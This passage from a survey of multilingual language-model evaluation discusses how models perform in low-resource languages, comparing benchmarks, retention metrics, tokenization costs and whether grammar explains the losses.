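| Language | Average length of reference summary | Zero-shot ROUGE-L | With ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atayal | 17 words | 13.0 | 50.4 |
| Amis | 75 words | 14.5 | 30.0 |
| Paiwan | 297 words | 19.4 | 20.1 |

The gain was largest where the summaries were shortest. Many of the articles describe a place or a tribe in similar terms, so a model that sees ten such summaries can reuse their sentences and change the details. Human evaluation of GPT-4o's output supports this explanation. Its summaries matched the tone and format of the examples but often contained invented facts, such as the wrong number of ethnic groups. When it wrote about other subjects, particularly countries, it made significant grammatical errors. The correct grammar in the other summaries may therefore have come from the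 examples.

After Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral and LLaMA on the summaries, the two models wrote more fluently, but their text often made little sense and most of their scores fell. Fluent text therefore doesn't prove that a model understood the article, and a model with a low ROUGE score may still write grammatically.

### Writing freely in six languages

Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, asked three models to write sentences and short paragraphs in six South-east Asian languages, with no source text to translate. They class Indonesian and Vietnamese as medium-resource, Javanese and Minangkabau as low-resource, and Acehnese and Hitu as extremely low-resource. They assume that the models' training data contained no Hitu, a small language of Indonesia's Maluku Islands.

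The researchers compared three prompts. The first contained only a request for a text about a topic such as food or travel. The second added three example texts by a native speaker. The third included three examples and 300 dictionary words, with their meanings and often example sentences.

Two raters per language then scored a sample of the texts for fluency from 1 to 5. A program also counted words missing from the language's dictionary, as a sign that the model had switched to another language. The table compares the plain request with the prompt that included the word list. Fluency scores are for sentences of about five words, and all figures are averages over the three models.

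| Language | Fluency, plain request | Fluency, with word list | Words not in dictionary, plain request | Words not in dictionary, with word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.99 | 4.97 | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Vietnamese | 4.67 | 4.54 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Javanese | 3.96 | 3.74 | 25.2% | 9.0% |
| Minangkabau | 3.50 | 4.32 | 37.0% | 6.4% |
| Acehnese | 3.07 | 4.34 | 41.3% | 6.4% |
| Hitu | 1.79 | 3.39 | 83.6% | 6.0% |

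With a plain request, fluency was lower and the share of unknown words was higher in less well-resourced languages. The exact share is hard to interpret because the Hitu dictionary has only 1,347 words, compared with 71,017 for Indonesian, so it must lack many genuine Hitu words. With the third prompt, the models took their words from the same dictionary the program used for scoring, which guaranteed an improvement.

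The measure also treats refusals as failed attempts. In one published example, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied in English that it did not know Hitu well enough to write an accurate sentence. The reply received the lowest fluency score, and nearly all its words would count as the wrong language. But this reply is better than a confident sentence in Indonesian for someone who needs reliable Hitu.

The fluency scores suggest that missing vocabulary explains a good part of the failure. In Hitu, three examples raised the score for five-word sentences from 1.79 to 2.28, and adding the word list raised it to 3.39. Even with the word list, the models' Hitu was far from perfect, and paragraphs scored only 2.83. Grammar probably accounts for some of the remaining gap, since longer texts require more of it. The experiment does not cleanly separate vocabulary from grammar, because the dictionary entries also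 gave parts of speech and example sentences.

Scores differ as much between models as between languages, which the averages don't show. A language that one model can hardly write may be easy for another. On 15-word sentences in Minangkabau, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 4.87 with a plain request, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.08. Even in Acehnese, Gemini scored 4.65 without any help. A word list mainly helps a model that lacks the vocabulary. In Minangkabau, it raised Claude's score to 3.37 but lowered Gemini's to 4.55.

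### Narrow vocabulary

A model can write correct sentences but keep using the same few words. Sinanta and colleagues measured this by counting sequences of one to five words across 100 texts. For each length, they divided the number of different sequences by the total number of sequences, then averaged the five results:

diversity = average over n = 1 to 5 of (different n-word sequences / all n-word sequences)

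A sequence counts as different only the first time it appears, and only if all its words are in the dictionary. A model that wrote the same sentence 100 times would score close to zero.

For five-word sentences, a plain request gave a diversity score of 0.54 in Indonesian, 0.23 in Minangkabau and 0.03 in Hitu. With the word list, the scores rose to 0.87, 0.80 and 0.75. The main problem with the plain request in Hitu was that the words were not Hitu. In Indonesian, nearly all the words from the plain request were in the dictionary, but the model still repeated itself, so a narrow vocabulary is not only a problem in low-resource languages.

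Repetition gets worse as a model writes more. When Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote Minangkabau sentences from the plain request, diversity fell from 0.32 after 100 sentences to about 0.15 after 1,000. The later sentences therefore add little new material for researchers who want to use model-written text for training.

Part of the repetition comes from the prompts. The plain request varied only by topic, and there were 20 topics, so a model writing 1,000 sentences received each request about 50 times. The third prompt gave the model new words each time. A person asked 50 times to write five words about food would also repeat themselves, and the study has no human texts for comparison.

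### Sorting the errors in a faulty text

To find out how much of bad writing is due to syntax, someone has to sort its errors into wrong words, wrong forms and wrong order. A paragraph that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in Hitu with the help of the word list shows how difficult this can be. It begins:

*Baba laha ina una hetu ele luma asusu kula hatu pata maroto nale tolua.*

The paragraph received a 3 for fluency, which the rating guide describes as clear in meaning but with some grammatical errors or awkward constructions. Sinanta and colleagues do not translate it or mark the errors. *Manusia*, the Indonesian word for a human being, appears later in the paragraph, but only someone who knows Hitu could tell whether it is a mistake or an ordinary loanword. The score alone can't show whether the writer needed better vocabulary, endings or word order.

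The English examples in the rating guide show what such sorting would involve. The researchers wrote this one to illustrate a score of 2: "She go market yesterday buy apples for she family."

| Type of error | Error | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | None | |
| Wrong form | "go", and "she" before "family" | "went", "her" |
| Wrong order | None | |
| Missing word | Before "market" and before "buy" | "to the", "to" |

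All the content words are right, so a reader can easily recover the meaning, yet nobody could send the sentence to a customer.

A low fluency score can also come from vocabulary alone. The word list lowered fluency in Vietnamese and Javanese, and Sinanta and colleagues asked the raters why. In both languages, raters had marked down sentences for words that were valid but sounded strange to them. The Vietnamese dictionary contained uncommon words and lacked more familiar ones. The Javanese dictionary mainly covered the variety spoken in Yogyakarta, while the rater spoke the Arekan dialect.

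## Comparing the loss across tasks on one scale

The tests described so far use accuracy, F1, chrF and ratings from 1 to 5, so their raw scores don't show on which task performance drops most in a low-resource language. Even accuracies can be hard to compare. Suppose a model scores 90% in English and 60% in Wolof on each of two tests. One is a yes/no test, where guessing earns 50%, so the model has lost three-quarters of its lead over guessing. The other is a set of arithmetic problems, where guessing earns almost nothing, so it has lost only about a third.

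A task's difficulty also affects the size of the gap. *XLGoBench* (2026) tests models on algorithmic tasks at several levels of complexity. At the lowest levels, models scored close to 100% in every language, and gaps appeared only at intermediate levels. *XLGoBench* reports each language's gap from English as a percentage. This puts different tasks on one scale, but it can't reveal a weakness when the task is too easy.

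### Calculating retention

Retention is the share of a model's above-chance English score that it keeps in another language:

retention = (score in the language − chance) / (English score − chance)

A retention of 1 means the model does as well as in English, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. In the Wolof example, retention is 0.25 on the yes/no test and 0.67 on arithmetic.

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) combines 22 datasets into a benchmark of 15 tasks in 64 African languages. The full benchmark is poorly suited to comparing tasks because each task covers different languages. For example, part-of-speech tagging covers 20 and restoring accents covers five. A smaller version, AfroBench-Lite, uses the same list of 14 African languages for its seven tasks. These languages range from Swahili, with 2.4 GB of web text, to Wolof, with 5 MB.

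The table shows GPT-4o's results on the smaller version, using the best of several prompts for each task. Chance is 100% divided by the number of possible answers. For translation, which is scored with chrF++, chance is provisionally set at zero.

| Task | Chance | English | African average | Points lost | Simple ratio | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 14.3 | 89.2 | 83.0 | 6.2 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
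| Intent | 2.5 | 86.2 | 78.4 | 7.8 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Reading | 25 | 84.3 | 70.3 | 14.0 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 88.8 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Translation | 0 | 70.2 | 43.6 | 26.6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Knowledge | 25 | 88.0 | 63.1 | 24.9 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Inference | 33.3 | 89.2 | 66.3 | 22.9 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

For inference, the calculation is:

retention = (66.3 − 33.3) / (89.2 − 33.3) = 33.0 / 55.9 ≈ 0.59

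The task that appears worst affected depends on the scale. Arithmetic loses the most points, translation has the worst simple ratio, and inference has the lowest retention.

Topic and intent do best on all three scales, and their lead doesn't depend on the exact chance level. Replacing the 14.3% chance level with 25%, the score for always answering "science/technology", lowers topic retention only to 0.90.

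The order of the bottom four tasks is much less certain, because their retention scores are within 0.06 of each other. Inference may be last only because of the faulty Lingala test, on which every model in IrokoBench scored at chance. AfroBench uses the same data. If GPT-4o scored 33% in Lingala on AfroBench too, its average over the other 13 languages was about 69% and its retention was 0.64, which would put inference level with arithmetic.

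### What the English translation score measures

The 70.2 in the English row is probably GPT-4o's score for translating English into French. Ojo and colleagues don't explain the figure, but it must refer to a language other than English because the test is translation from English. Their appendix charts French alongside the African languages for the same test.

If so, the 0.62 compares writing African languages with writing French, which models do unusually well. In the mSTEB tests by Beyene and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 56.5 when translating the same collection of sentences from English into the languages of western, northern and southern Europe. Using that average as the reference raises retention to 0.77.

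The assumed chance level of zero has the opposite effect. Languages share letters, names and numbers, so even a useless translation shares some character sequences with the reference. Micallef and Borg (2025), in *MELABenchv1*, tested a version of BLOOM with three billion parameters on Maltese, which is not among the model's training languages. After seeing one example, it scored 14.9 chrF but only 0.6 BLEU. If 15 is the real floor for AfroBench, retention against French falls to 0.52:

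(43.6 − 15) / (70.2 − 15) ≈ 0.52

Any floor above about 5 would put translation below inference. Depending on these two choices, translation is either clearly the worst of the seven tasks or about as well preserved as reading. The 0.62 is too uncertain to support a claim about syntax.

Azime and colleagues, who republished AfroBench-Lite scores in 2026, say translation into African languages is notably harder than the other tasks because it requires both understanding and generation. The explanation is plausible, but a chrF++ score of 47 cannot be compared directly with an accuracy of 60%, because the two metrics measure different things.

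*AfriqueLLM* (2026) runs the same seven tasks but scores translation with SSA-COMET, which agrees better with human judgements in African languages. However, a COMET score also has no obvious chance level, so researchers would have to measure one, for example by scoring translations paired with the wrong sentences.

### When retention misleads

Retention is measured against the English score, which can be wrong. GPT-4o scored only 84.3% on AfroBench's English reading test, but on the same questions Beyene and colleagues found an average of 92.6% across western, northern and southern European languages. GPT-4o is unlikely to read English worse than it reads the average European language, so some of its English answers in AfroBench were probably marked wrong because of their format. Using 92.6% as the reference lowers its reading retention from 0.76 to 0.67.

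Newer models show the problem more clearly. GPT-4.1 retains 0.76 on knowledge, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o. Its retention is higher because its English score is lower, at 71.4% rather than 88.0%. Its average on African languages, 60.2%, is also lower than GPT-4o's.

Llama 4 scored 11.2% on the English knowledge questions and 15.8% on the African ones, both well below the 25% expected from guessing. The formula turns these two failures into a respectable retention:

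(15.8 − 25) / (11.2 − 25) ≈ 0.67

Llama 4 scored exactly 25% on reading in English, which is chance level, so the retention formula divides by zero. Retention is meaningful only if the English score is well above chance.

English may also be the wrong baseline, as in da Silva and Eicher's article-reading test, where the reference answers favoured the English version. The average score in the 16 other languages was 83% of the English score but 96% of the Portuguese score.

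Errors in a translated test have a similar effect. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a task that models solve almost perfectly in English. GPT-5 lost 17.6% in French and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 15.2%, sometimes more than in Swahili or Telugu. All the models did relatively badly in French and well in Russian, which suggests a problem with the French questions. The paper attributes skewed results of this kind to translation errors and details of the evaluation.

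Finally, an average retention can describe no real language. In the IrokoBench scores, GPT-4o's arithmetic retention was 0.94 in Swahili and 0.33 in Wolof.

### Scores for newer models

AfroBench tested a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024, which far stronger models have since replaced. The latest AfroBench-Lite scores from Ojo and colleagues cover models from 2025. The table gives these models' retention, leaving out reading and knowledge because of the doubtful English scores. The chance level for translation is again assumed to be zero.

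| Task | Gemma 2 27B (2024) | GPT-4o (2024) | Gemma 3 27B (2025) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | GPT-4.1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Intent | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Arithmetic | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Translation | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Inference | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The closed models, GPT and Gemini, show the same pattern in both years, losing little in labelling and much more in the other three tasks. The loss shrank most in arithmetic, though GPT-4.1's loss is smaller partly because its English score is six points below GPT-4o's.

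Gemma 2 doesn't fit the pattern. It lost almost two-thirds of its margin above chance on intent, a labelling task, and a smaller share on translation. The list of 40 English labels was probably part of the problem. On the full benchmark, five solved examples, too few to teach a model much Shona or Igbo, raised its intent accuracy from 35.2% to 56.7%. Labelling is therefore not always the safest task for a weak model, particularly when the list of labels is long.

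The retention gap in translation is probably smaller for current models, since GPT-5.5 scored 0.74 in M-GATE's lowest tier and 0.89 in its highest. M-GATE measures preserved meaning rather than matching characters, so its scores can't be added to the table.

### GPT-4o compared with fine-tuned models

Comparing GPT-4o with a fine-tuned baseline does not require an English score, because both have scores on the same test in the same languages. The table gives averages from the full benchmark, which covers more languages than the smaller version.

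| Task | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned baseline | GPT-4o's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 64.3 | 61.4 | +2.9 |
| Topic | 74.8 | 74.4 | +0.4 |
| Sentiment | 68.0 | 72.1 | −4.1 |
| Translation into African languages | 35.1 | 40.4 | −5.3 |
| Translation out of African languages | 40.7 | 47.8 | −7.1 |
| Hate speech | 63.5 | 77.2 | −13.7 |
| Intent | 74.0 | 93.7 | −19.7 |
| Restoring accents | 54.9 | 79.4 | −24.5 |
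| Part-of-speech tagging | 62.8 | 89.4 | −26.6 |
| Finding names | 40.7 | 84.6 | −43.9 |

GPT-4o is almost 27 points behind at part-of-speech tagging, and even further behind at finding dates and the names of people, places and organisations. Taken alone, the tagging result supports the syntax claim, because the texts are whole news sentences and the right tag can depend on the surrounding words. But finding names and dates is largely lexical. A reader who knows no Yoruba can spot "Lagos" in a Yoruba sentence and recognise many other names by their capital letters.

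The output format may explain part of both losses. For tagging, the model has to copy every word in order and pair it with one of 17 tags. For names, it has to write a label, a colon and the name, separate the entries with dollar signs, and never put two names under one label. The baseline assigns a label to each word directly, so it can't break these rules.

Other results support this explanation. Aya-101, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, scored zero on both tagging and names but 70.3 on topics. Gemma 2 27B beat GPT-4o at finding names, 50.8 to 40.7, although it was weaker on most other tasks. When Ojo and colleagues added five examples to the prompt, Gemma's score for names fell to 14.5, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's tagging accuracy fell from 60.8% to 33.2%. Because the examples were correct, these drops are unlikely to reflect a loss of grammatical knowledge.

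Format may not explain everything. The baseline also learned the annotators' conventions from many examples, such as how they distinguished adjectives from determiners. Five examples hardly changed GPT-4o's tagging accuracy, so the model may have needed many more to learn those conventions, or it may have misread the grammar. An English tagging score would help separate these possibilities, but Ojo and colleagues don't give one.

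Ojo and colleagues introduced the accents test in AfroBench. They removed the accents and tone marks from sentences in Fon, Ghomálá', Igbo, Wolof and Yoruba and asked models to put them back. In these languages, a mark can distinguish two words that otherwise look the same, so the task depends on vocabulary and sometimes on context.

Its scores have a high floor because a model that returns the sentence unchanged already matches many of the characters. Gemma 1.1 7B, one of the weakest models overall, scored 50.8, only four points below GPT-4o. Five examples raised GPT-4o's average by nearly eight points and its score in Ghomálá', a language of Cameroon, by 16. The examples may have taught GPT-4o which marks the language uses, which is knowledge of spelling rather than syntax.

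The intent result shows that retention and baseline comparisons measure different things. GPT-4o kept 0.91 of its English performance on intent, which is the figure a researcher studying the language gap would care about. But it was 20 points behind the baseline, which would matter more to a company choosing a system for Hausa customers. GPT-4o also falls well short of perfect in English, so much of its weakness comes from the task.

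### Checking the pattern against mSTEB

mSTEB tests topic labelling, reading comprehension and translation on the same FLORES sentences, so differences in subject matter can't explain why one task loses more than another. It also reports translation in both directions. Inference comes from separate datasets.

The table gives retention for African languages relative to the languages of western, northern and southern Europe instead of English. It uses Beyene and colleagues' regional averages and a chance level of zero for translation.

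| Task | Languages tested worldwide | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 205 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Reading | 122 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Translation into English | 204 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Inference | 59 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Translation out of English | 204 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's topic retention is 0.76 in mSTEB, lower than the 0.92 in AfroBench-Lite, mainly because mSTEB includes many more African languages with very little text. Performance on topic labelling drops little in Swahili or Zulu, but it can drop a lot in languages with less text.

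Translation out of English has the lowest retention for all three models, 0.09 to 0.14 below translation into English. Some of that gap could come from the scoring, since chrF++ penalizes the same mistake more heavily in some languages than in others.

Models lose nearly as much performance on inference as on writing, even though an inference answer is only one word. The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the inference tests cover far fewer languages than the topic labelling tests.

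In the Americas and Oceania, GPT-4o's retention is 0.90 on topics but only 0.31 on inference. Using these figures to compare the tasks would be misleading, because the difference comes largely from the choice of languages. The inference data includes 11 of the region's languages, among them Otomi and Wixarika from Mexico, while the other text tests include only a few.

Beyene and colleagues also group Gemini's scores by language family. They include only languages that also have speech data, which makes the sets of languages more similar across tasks. Atlantic-Congo languages retain 0.90 of the Indo-European score on topics, 0.77 on reading and 0.78 on translation into English. The loss is about the same for answering a question about a passage as for translating a sentence, and less than half as large for choosing a topic.

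### Labelling and writing in Maltese

Micallef and Borg tested 55 models with public weights on six labelling tasks and five writing tasks in Maltese. More models came close to the fine-tuned baselines on labelling than on writing, and scores near zero were common only on the writing tasks. The researchers conclude that generating text is much harder than understanding it.

The two kinds of task had different scoring rules, however. For labelling, the software chose the permitted label with the highest probability, so every model gave a valid answer. For writing, it scored whatever text the model produced, so a model that returned nothing or replied in English could score very badly even if it had some ability in Maltese.

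A single solved example changed many of the results. The table shows macro-F1 on SIB-200 topics and chrF for translating FLORES sentences into Maltese.

| Model | Topic, no example | Topic, one example | Translation, no example | Translation, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, post-trained | 60.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 | 52.4 |
| EuroLLM 9B, base | 38.7 | 65.1 | 0.0 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained | 43.6 | 56.7 | 39.9 | 43.7 |
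| Aya-101 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 54.3 |

Gemma and EuroLLM must already have known a fair amount of Maltese, because a model can't learn to write it from one sentence. Their zeros show only that they did not respond to the instruction in the expected way. Reporting only the first attempt would have made them look completely unable to write Maltese.

Aya-101, the best model overall, scored far below the baseline on some writing tasks. On one translation test, it scored 57.8 chrF when given an example, while the baseline scored 75.9. The baseline for this test was mT5-Small, a model with 300 million parameters that Micallef and Borg had fine-tuned on a million sentence pairs. On summaries of European Union documents, Aya-101 scored 8.2 and the baseline scored 51.5. The long documents had to be cut to fit, so the summary scores partly measure how much text a model can take in.

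The results vary even among writing tasks. When the task was to turn a list of facts into Maltese sentences, Aya scored 36.0 without an example and 41.2 with one, compared with 31.6 for the baseline. These scores contradict Micallef and Borg's statement that prompted models did worse than the baselines on everything except sentiment. The baseline was trained on noisy machine translations, which probably lowered its score.

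GPT-4o did much better than Aya in a small trial with 100 examples per task. It scored 74.4 chrF on FLORES translation into Maltese and 61.8 on writing sentences from facts. Micallef and Borg could not include it in the labelling tests because they had no access to its probabilities. Maltese has unusually good parallel text, so these scores are weak evidence about Fon or Wolof, but they show that models do not always fail to write low-resource languages.

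### Which forms of the syntax claim survive

The evidence doesn't support the broadest version of the claim, that performance falls more on tasks that require more grammar. It falls about as much on knowledge questions as on translation, although a reader can understand many of those questions from the technical terms. It falls nearly as much on arithmetic, and the largest gap between GPT-4o and a fine-tuned model is in finding names.

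The evidence better supports the narrower claim that tasks a model can do from a few content words lose the least. Topic labelling has the highest or nearly the highest retention for every model in AfroBench-Lite and mSTEB. It still loses a lot in languages with very little text, and long lists of labels can also cause large losses. This pattern doesn't show that grammar causes the losses on other tasks, because reading, inference and translation require more vocabulary than topic labelling as well as more syntax.

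The evidence moderately supports the view that models lose more performance when writing low-resource languages than when reading them. All three models in mSTEB did relatively worse translating out of English than into it, but the scoring is uneven, and writing requires the right vocabulary as well as the right word endings.

Models also do much worse on grammar itself when text is scarce. Chen and Jumelet's tier averages for agreement in base models work out to a retention of only 0.32 in the lowest tier, relative to the highest. Many languages in the lowest tier have far less text than those in AfroBench, so it would be wrong to attribute the difference between this figure and the 0.92 for topics to syntax.

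### A fairer comparison

No study described here varies only the grammar. mSTEB uses the same sentences for three tasks, but the required answer is a topic in one, a letter in another and a whole translation in the third. Moskvina and colleagues' questions about who deceived whom depend on grammar, but their study has no easier task on the same sentences, and all 12 of its languages have more text than Fon.

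A fair test would ask two questions about each sentence. For "The girl followed the boy to the market", they could be:

- Word question: did they go to the market or the school?
- Grammar question: who followed the other, the girl or the boy?

Both questions have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50% on each. The word question requires knowing only the word for "market". The grammar question requires using word order or endings, because both people appear in the sentence and either could have followed the other. Half the sentences would reverse the roles, so a model couldn't succeed by always choosing the first person mentioned.

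The same models would answer both questions in English and in languages from several resource tiers. The extra loss from grammar is then:

extra loss = (English − language, grammar questions) − (English − language, word questions)

The following scores are invented:

| Question | English | Low-resource language | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 95% | 85% | 10 | 0.78 |
| Grammar | 90% | 60% | 30 | 0.25 |

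The extra loss is 20 points. With 400 questions of each kind in each language, the margin of error would be about seven points, so a result this large would be convincing. An extra loss that grew as the amount of text shrank would support the syntax claim for comprehension, while one that stayed near zero would count against it.

The researchers would first have to check that the model knows the words. They could use the method in *ChiKhaPo* (2025), which tests single words both into and out of a language, and then analyze sentences with unknown words separately. Native speakers would also have to answer the questions, in case the grammar is ambiguous in one language. To catch errors in the prompts, the researchers could do what *XLGoBench* did. It translated prompts from the worst-performing languages back into English and compared the results with those for the original prompt. The questions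 would need to be hard enough that the model scores below 100% in English.

Writing needs a separate version, since a model may understand an ending that it can't produce. The Swahili sentence *Watoto wanahesabu pesa sokoni* ("The children are counting money at the market") could have one of two gaps:

| Gap | What the model sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word | *Watoto wanahesabu ___ sokoni*, with the English translation | *pesa* or *fedha* |
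| Grammar | *Watoto ___ pesa sokoni*, with the English translation and the verb stem *-hesabu* | *wanahesabu* |

Each answer is one word, and a speaker of the language can list the acceptable answers in advance, so the test needs neither chrF nor a judge. A model that writes *anahesabu* has the right verb but the wrong agreement, so it would lose the point only because of grammar.

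## Finding out why a model fails

The same poor score in Wolof or Fijian can come from missing vocabulary, rare grammatical forms, poor tokenization, confusion over the language's standard form or a badly worded prompt. Each cause needs a different remedy. A bigger dictionary, for instance, won't help a model that knows the words but replies in the wrong language. Several causes usually act at once, so a researcher has to find out how much each one lowers the score.

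### Too little text for each form

A shortage of text should hurt grammar more than vocabulary, because a collection may contain a word many times but each of its forms only rarely. The English verb "count" has four forms: *count*, *counts*, *counted* and *counting*. The Swahili verb *-hesabu* takes one prefix for the subject and another for the tense. Six persons and four common tenses, each with a positive and a negative version, give:

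6 × 4 × 2 = 48 forms

The real number of Swahili forms is much higher, since verbs also agree with the classes of non-human nouns and can take a prefix for the object. If each verb occurs 480 times in a collection, each English form occurs 120 times on average and each Swahili form only ten. Some forms are also used far more than others, so *wanahesabu* ("they are counting") will be fairly common, while *hamjahesabu* ("you all have not yet counted") may not occur at all.

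A model doesn't need every form in its training data, though. The prefix *wa-* occurs on many other verbs, so a model that has learned the parts of *wanahesabu* can build forms that were not in that data. The 48 forms become a serious obstacle when they are irregular, or when the model has not learned the parts.

Content words are easier to pick up, partly because a model can borrow them from a related language. In Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, the word for "violence" is *violenza*, as in Italian. Italian verb endings help much less, because they are often wrong in Sursilvan.

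One way to find out why a model fails is to give it the words it needs and see which errors remain, as Sinanta and colleagues did with their word lists. Another is to test it on common and rare forms of the same verb. If a model can write *wanahesabu* but not the rarer *hamjahesabu*, its problem is with the verb form rather than the vocabulary.

### Words that split into many tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are pieces from a list called the model's vocabulary. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) describes how developers build this list. They start with single letters, then repeatedly find the two pieces that most often appear side by side in a large collection of text and add the joined pair to the list. They stop when the list is full, which leaves rare words in pieces. In GPT-6.1's vocabulary, "meeting" is one token, while the Swedish *mötet* ("the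 meeting") becomes *mö* and *tet*.

That split could be bad for grammar. The Swedish word for "meeting" is *möte*, and the ending *-t* means "the". The tokenizer has split the noun and joined part of it to the ending, so the ending is never a separate token.

Some languages need many more tokens than Swedish. *The Tokenizer Tax* (2026), by the research group CLEAR, gives a sentence that takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic. IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, adds that token counts in one model varied by a factor of up to 17 across 200 languages. Asturian, a small language of Spain, needed comparatively few tokens because it uses the Latin alphabet and resembles better-resourced languages such as Italian.

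*Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) measured seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Amharic needed ten times as many tokens as English in the older tokenizers and 6.8 times as many in the newest commercial one. The indigenous languages of South America needed 1.6 to 2.7 times as many. A vocabulary built from Portuguese text reduced the excess for 11 of 13 languages that use the Latin alphabet. The reduction was about 24% for Guarani and Quechua.

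A shortage of text explains only part of these differences. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* tested about 7,000 tokenizers, each built for one of 97 languages. It found that token counts still varied widely when the tokenizers were trained on equal amounts of comparable text and had vocabularies of the same size.

Companies charge by the token, so extra tokens make a model more expensive to use. They also slow its replies and reduce how much text fits in its context window. It is harder to establish whether they also cause errors. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on IrokoBench's knowledge questions in 16 African languages. For every model and subject, accuracy was lower in languages that needed more tokens per word. But models tend both to split languages with little text into more tokens and to be poorly trained in them, so this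 link would appear even if the splitting did no harm. Reasoning models also narrowed the accuracy gaps, which suggests that models can overcome some of the disadvantage.

There is even less evidence about grammar. In MultiBLiMP, models were more likely to choose the wrong verb form when the correct one split into more tokens. That bias affects the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, and the same model might still write the correct form. Results for Tigrinya suggest that splitting text into many tokens does not always ruin translation. Tigrinya uses the same script as Amharic, so its sentences probably split into many tokens too. Yet in M-GATE's round-trip test, Claude Fable 5 did much better in Tigrinya than in Fijian, which uses the Latin alphabet.

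A direct way to test whether the tokenizer is at fault is to train two small models on the same text, one with a tokenizer that keeps word endings separate and one with a tokenizer that doesn't, and compare them on minimal pairs. Someone who can't train a model can at least sort the errors by token count. If the model fails more often on verb forms that split into many tokens than on equally common forms that don't, the tokenizer is a plausible cause.

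### Vocabulary use and translation quality

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, examined how much of a model's vocabulary each language uses. They tested 15 systems on 22 translation directions, with 3,000 examples of each, and calculated:

token activation rate = different tokens in the language's text / all tokens in the vocabulary

The Arabic text, for example, used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in one Qwen vocabulary, a rate of 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had low rates in nearly every model, and translation quality dropped in language pairs that included them.

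The table shows how closely COMET scores in five of the models correlated with the combined token activation rate of the two languages in each pair, and with the syntactic distance between them, taken from a database of grammatical features. With 22 pairs, a correlation weaker than about 0.42 in either direction could easily be chance.

| Model | Token activation rate | Syntactic distance |
|---|---|---|
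| Qwen3 4B | 0.66 | −0.50 |
| Tower-Plus 72B | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.32 | −0.19 |

The right-hand column gives mixed evidence for the syntax claim. Qwen3 4B did worse when the two languages' grammars differed more, and family relatedness hardly explains this, since the correlation between relatedness and the scores was only −0.13. But Gemma, Aya and DeepSeek show no clear link, so grammatical distance may be a problem mainly for some models. Grammatical distance also measures only how much two languages differ, so it doesn't show whether a model knows the grammar of either.

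The token activation rate is best understood as a rough guide to how much of a language a model saw in training. Qian and Scherrer describe it as showing how well a model uses its tokens while writing, but they calculate it from human-written text and the tokenizer alone. Two models with the same tokenizer would have the same rate even if one had never seen the language. To check the measure, they compared it with each language's published share of the training data for two models, and found rank correlations of 0.77 for Bloomz and 0.67 for EuroLLM, with ten languages each. In Bloomz, Portuguese had a higher rate than English, even though it made up only 5% of the training data and English made up 30%.

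The study also found lower scores for pairs without English. Those pairs came from different collections, such as TED talks and Swiss government texts, so the subject matter may explain some of the difference. Khmer and Tamil are also much better resourced than Fon or Hitu. Qian and Scherrer acknowledge that none of their correlations establishes a cause.

They also asked whether reasoning makes up for weak knowledge of a language. Models tended to write more reasoning when the target language had a low token activation rate, but the correlation was only −0.26. The benefit depended on the model. For Qwen3 4B, the pairs with more reasoning gained more in COMET over the non-reasoning version (correlation 0.79), while for DeepSeek V3.2 they gained less or lost more (−0.98). Sinanta and colleagues found a similar split in free writing. Averaged over Hitu, Minangkabau and Acehnese, reasoning lowered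 the share of words missing from the dictionary from 29% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash but raised it slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5. Turning reasoning on is therefore worth trying, but a poor result afterwards is little evidence about the cause.

### Errors that build up

A labelling task requires one choice, whereas a model that writes a sentence makes a choice at every token. Small differences in accuracy then grow. If a text needs 40 choices and the errors are independent, the results are:

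| Accuracy per choice | Chance of no errors in 40 choices | Average number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67% | 0.4 |
| 95% | 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13% | 2 |

These two models would differ by four points on a multiple-choice test but by 54 in a count of flawless texts. A model can therefore seem especially weak at writing when it is only slightly less accurate at every step.

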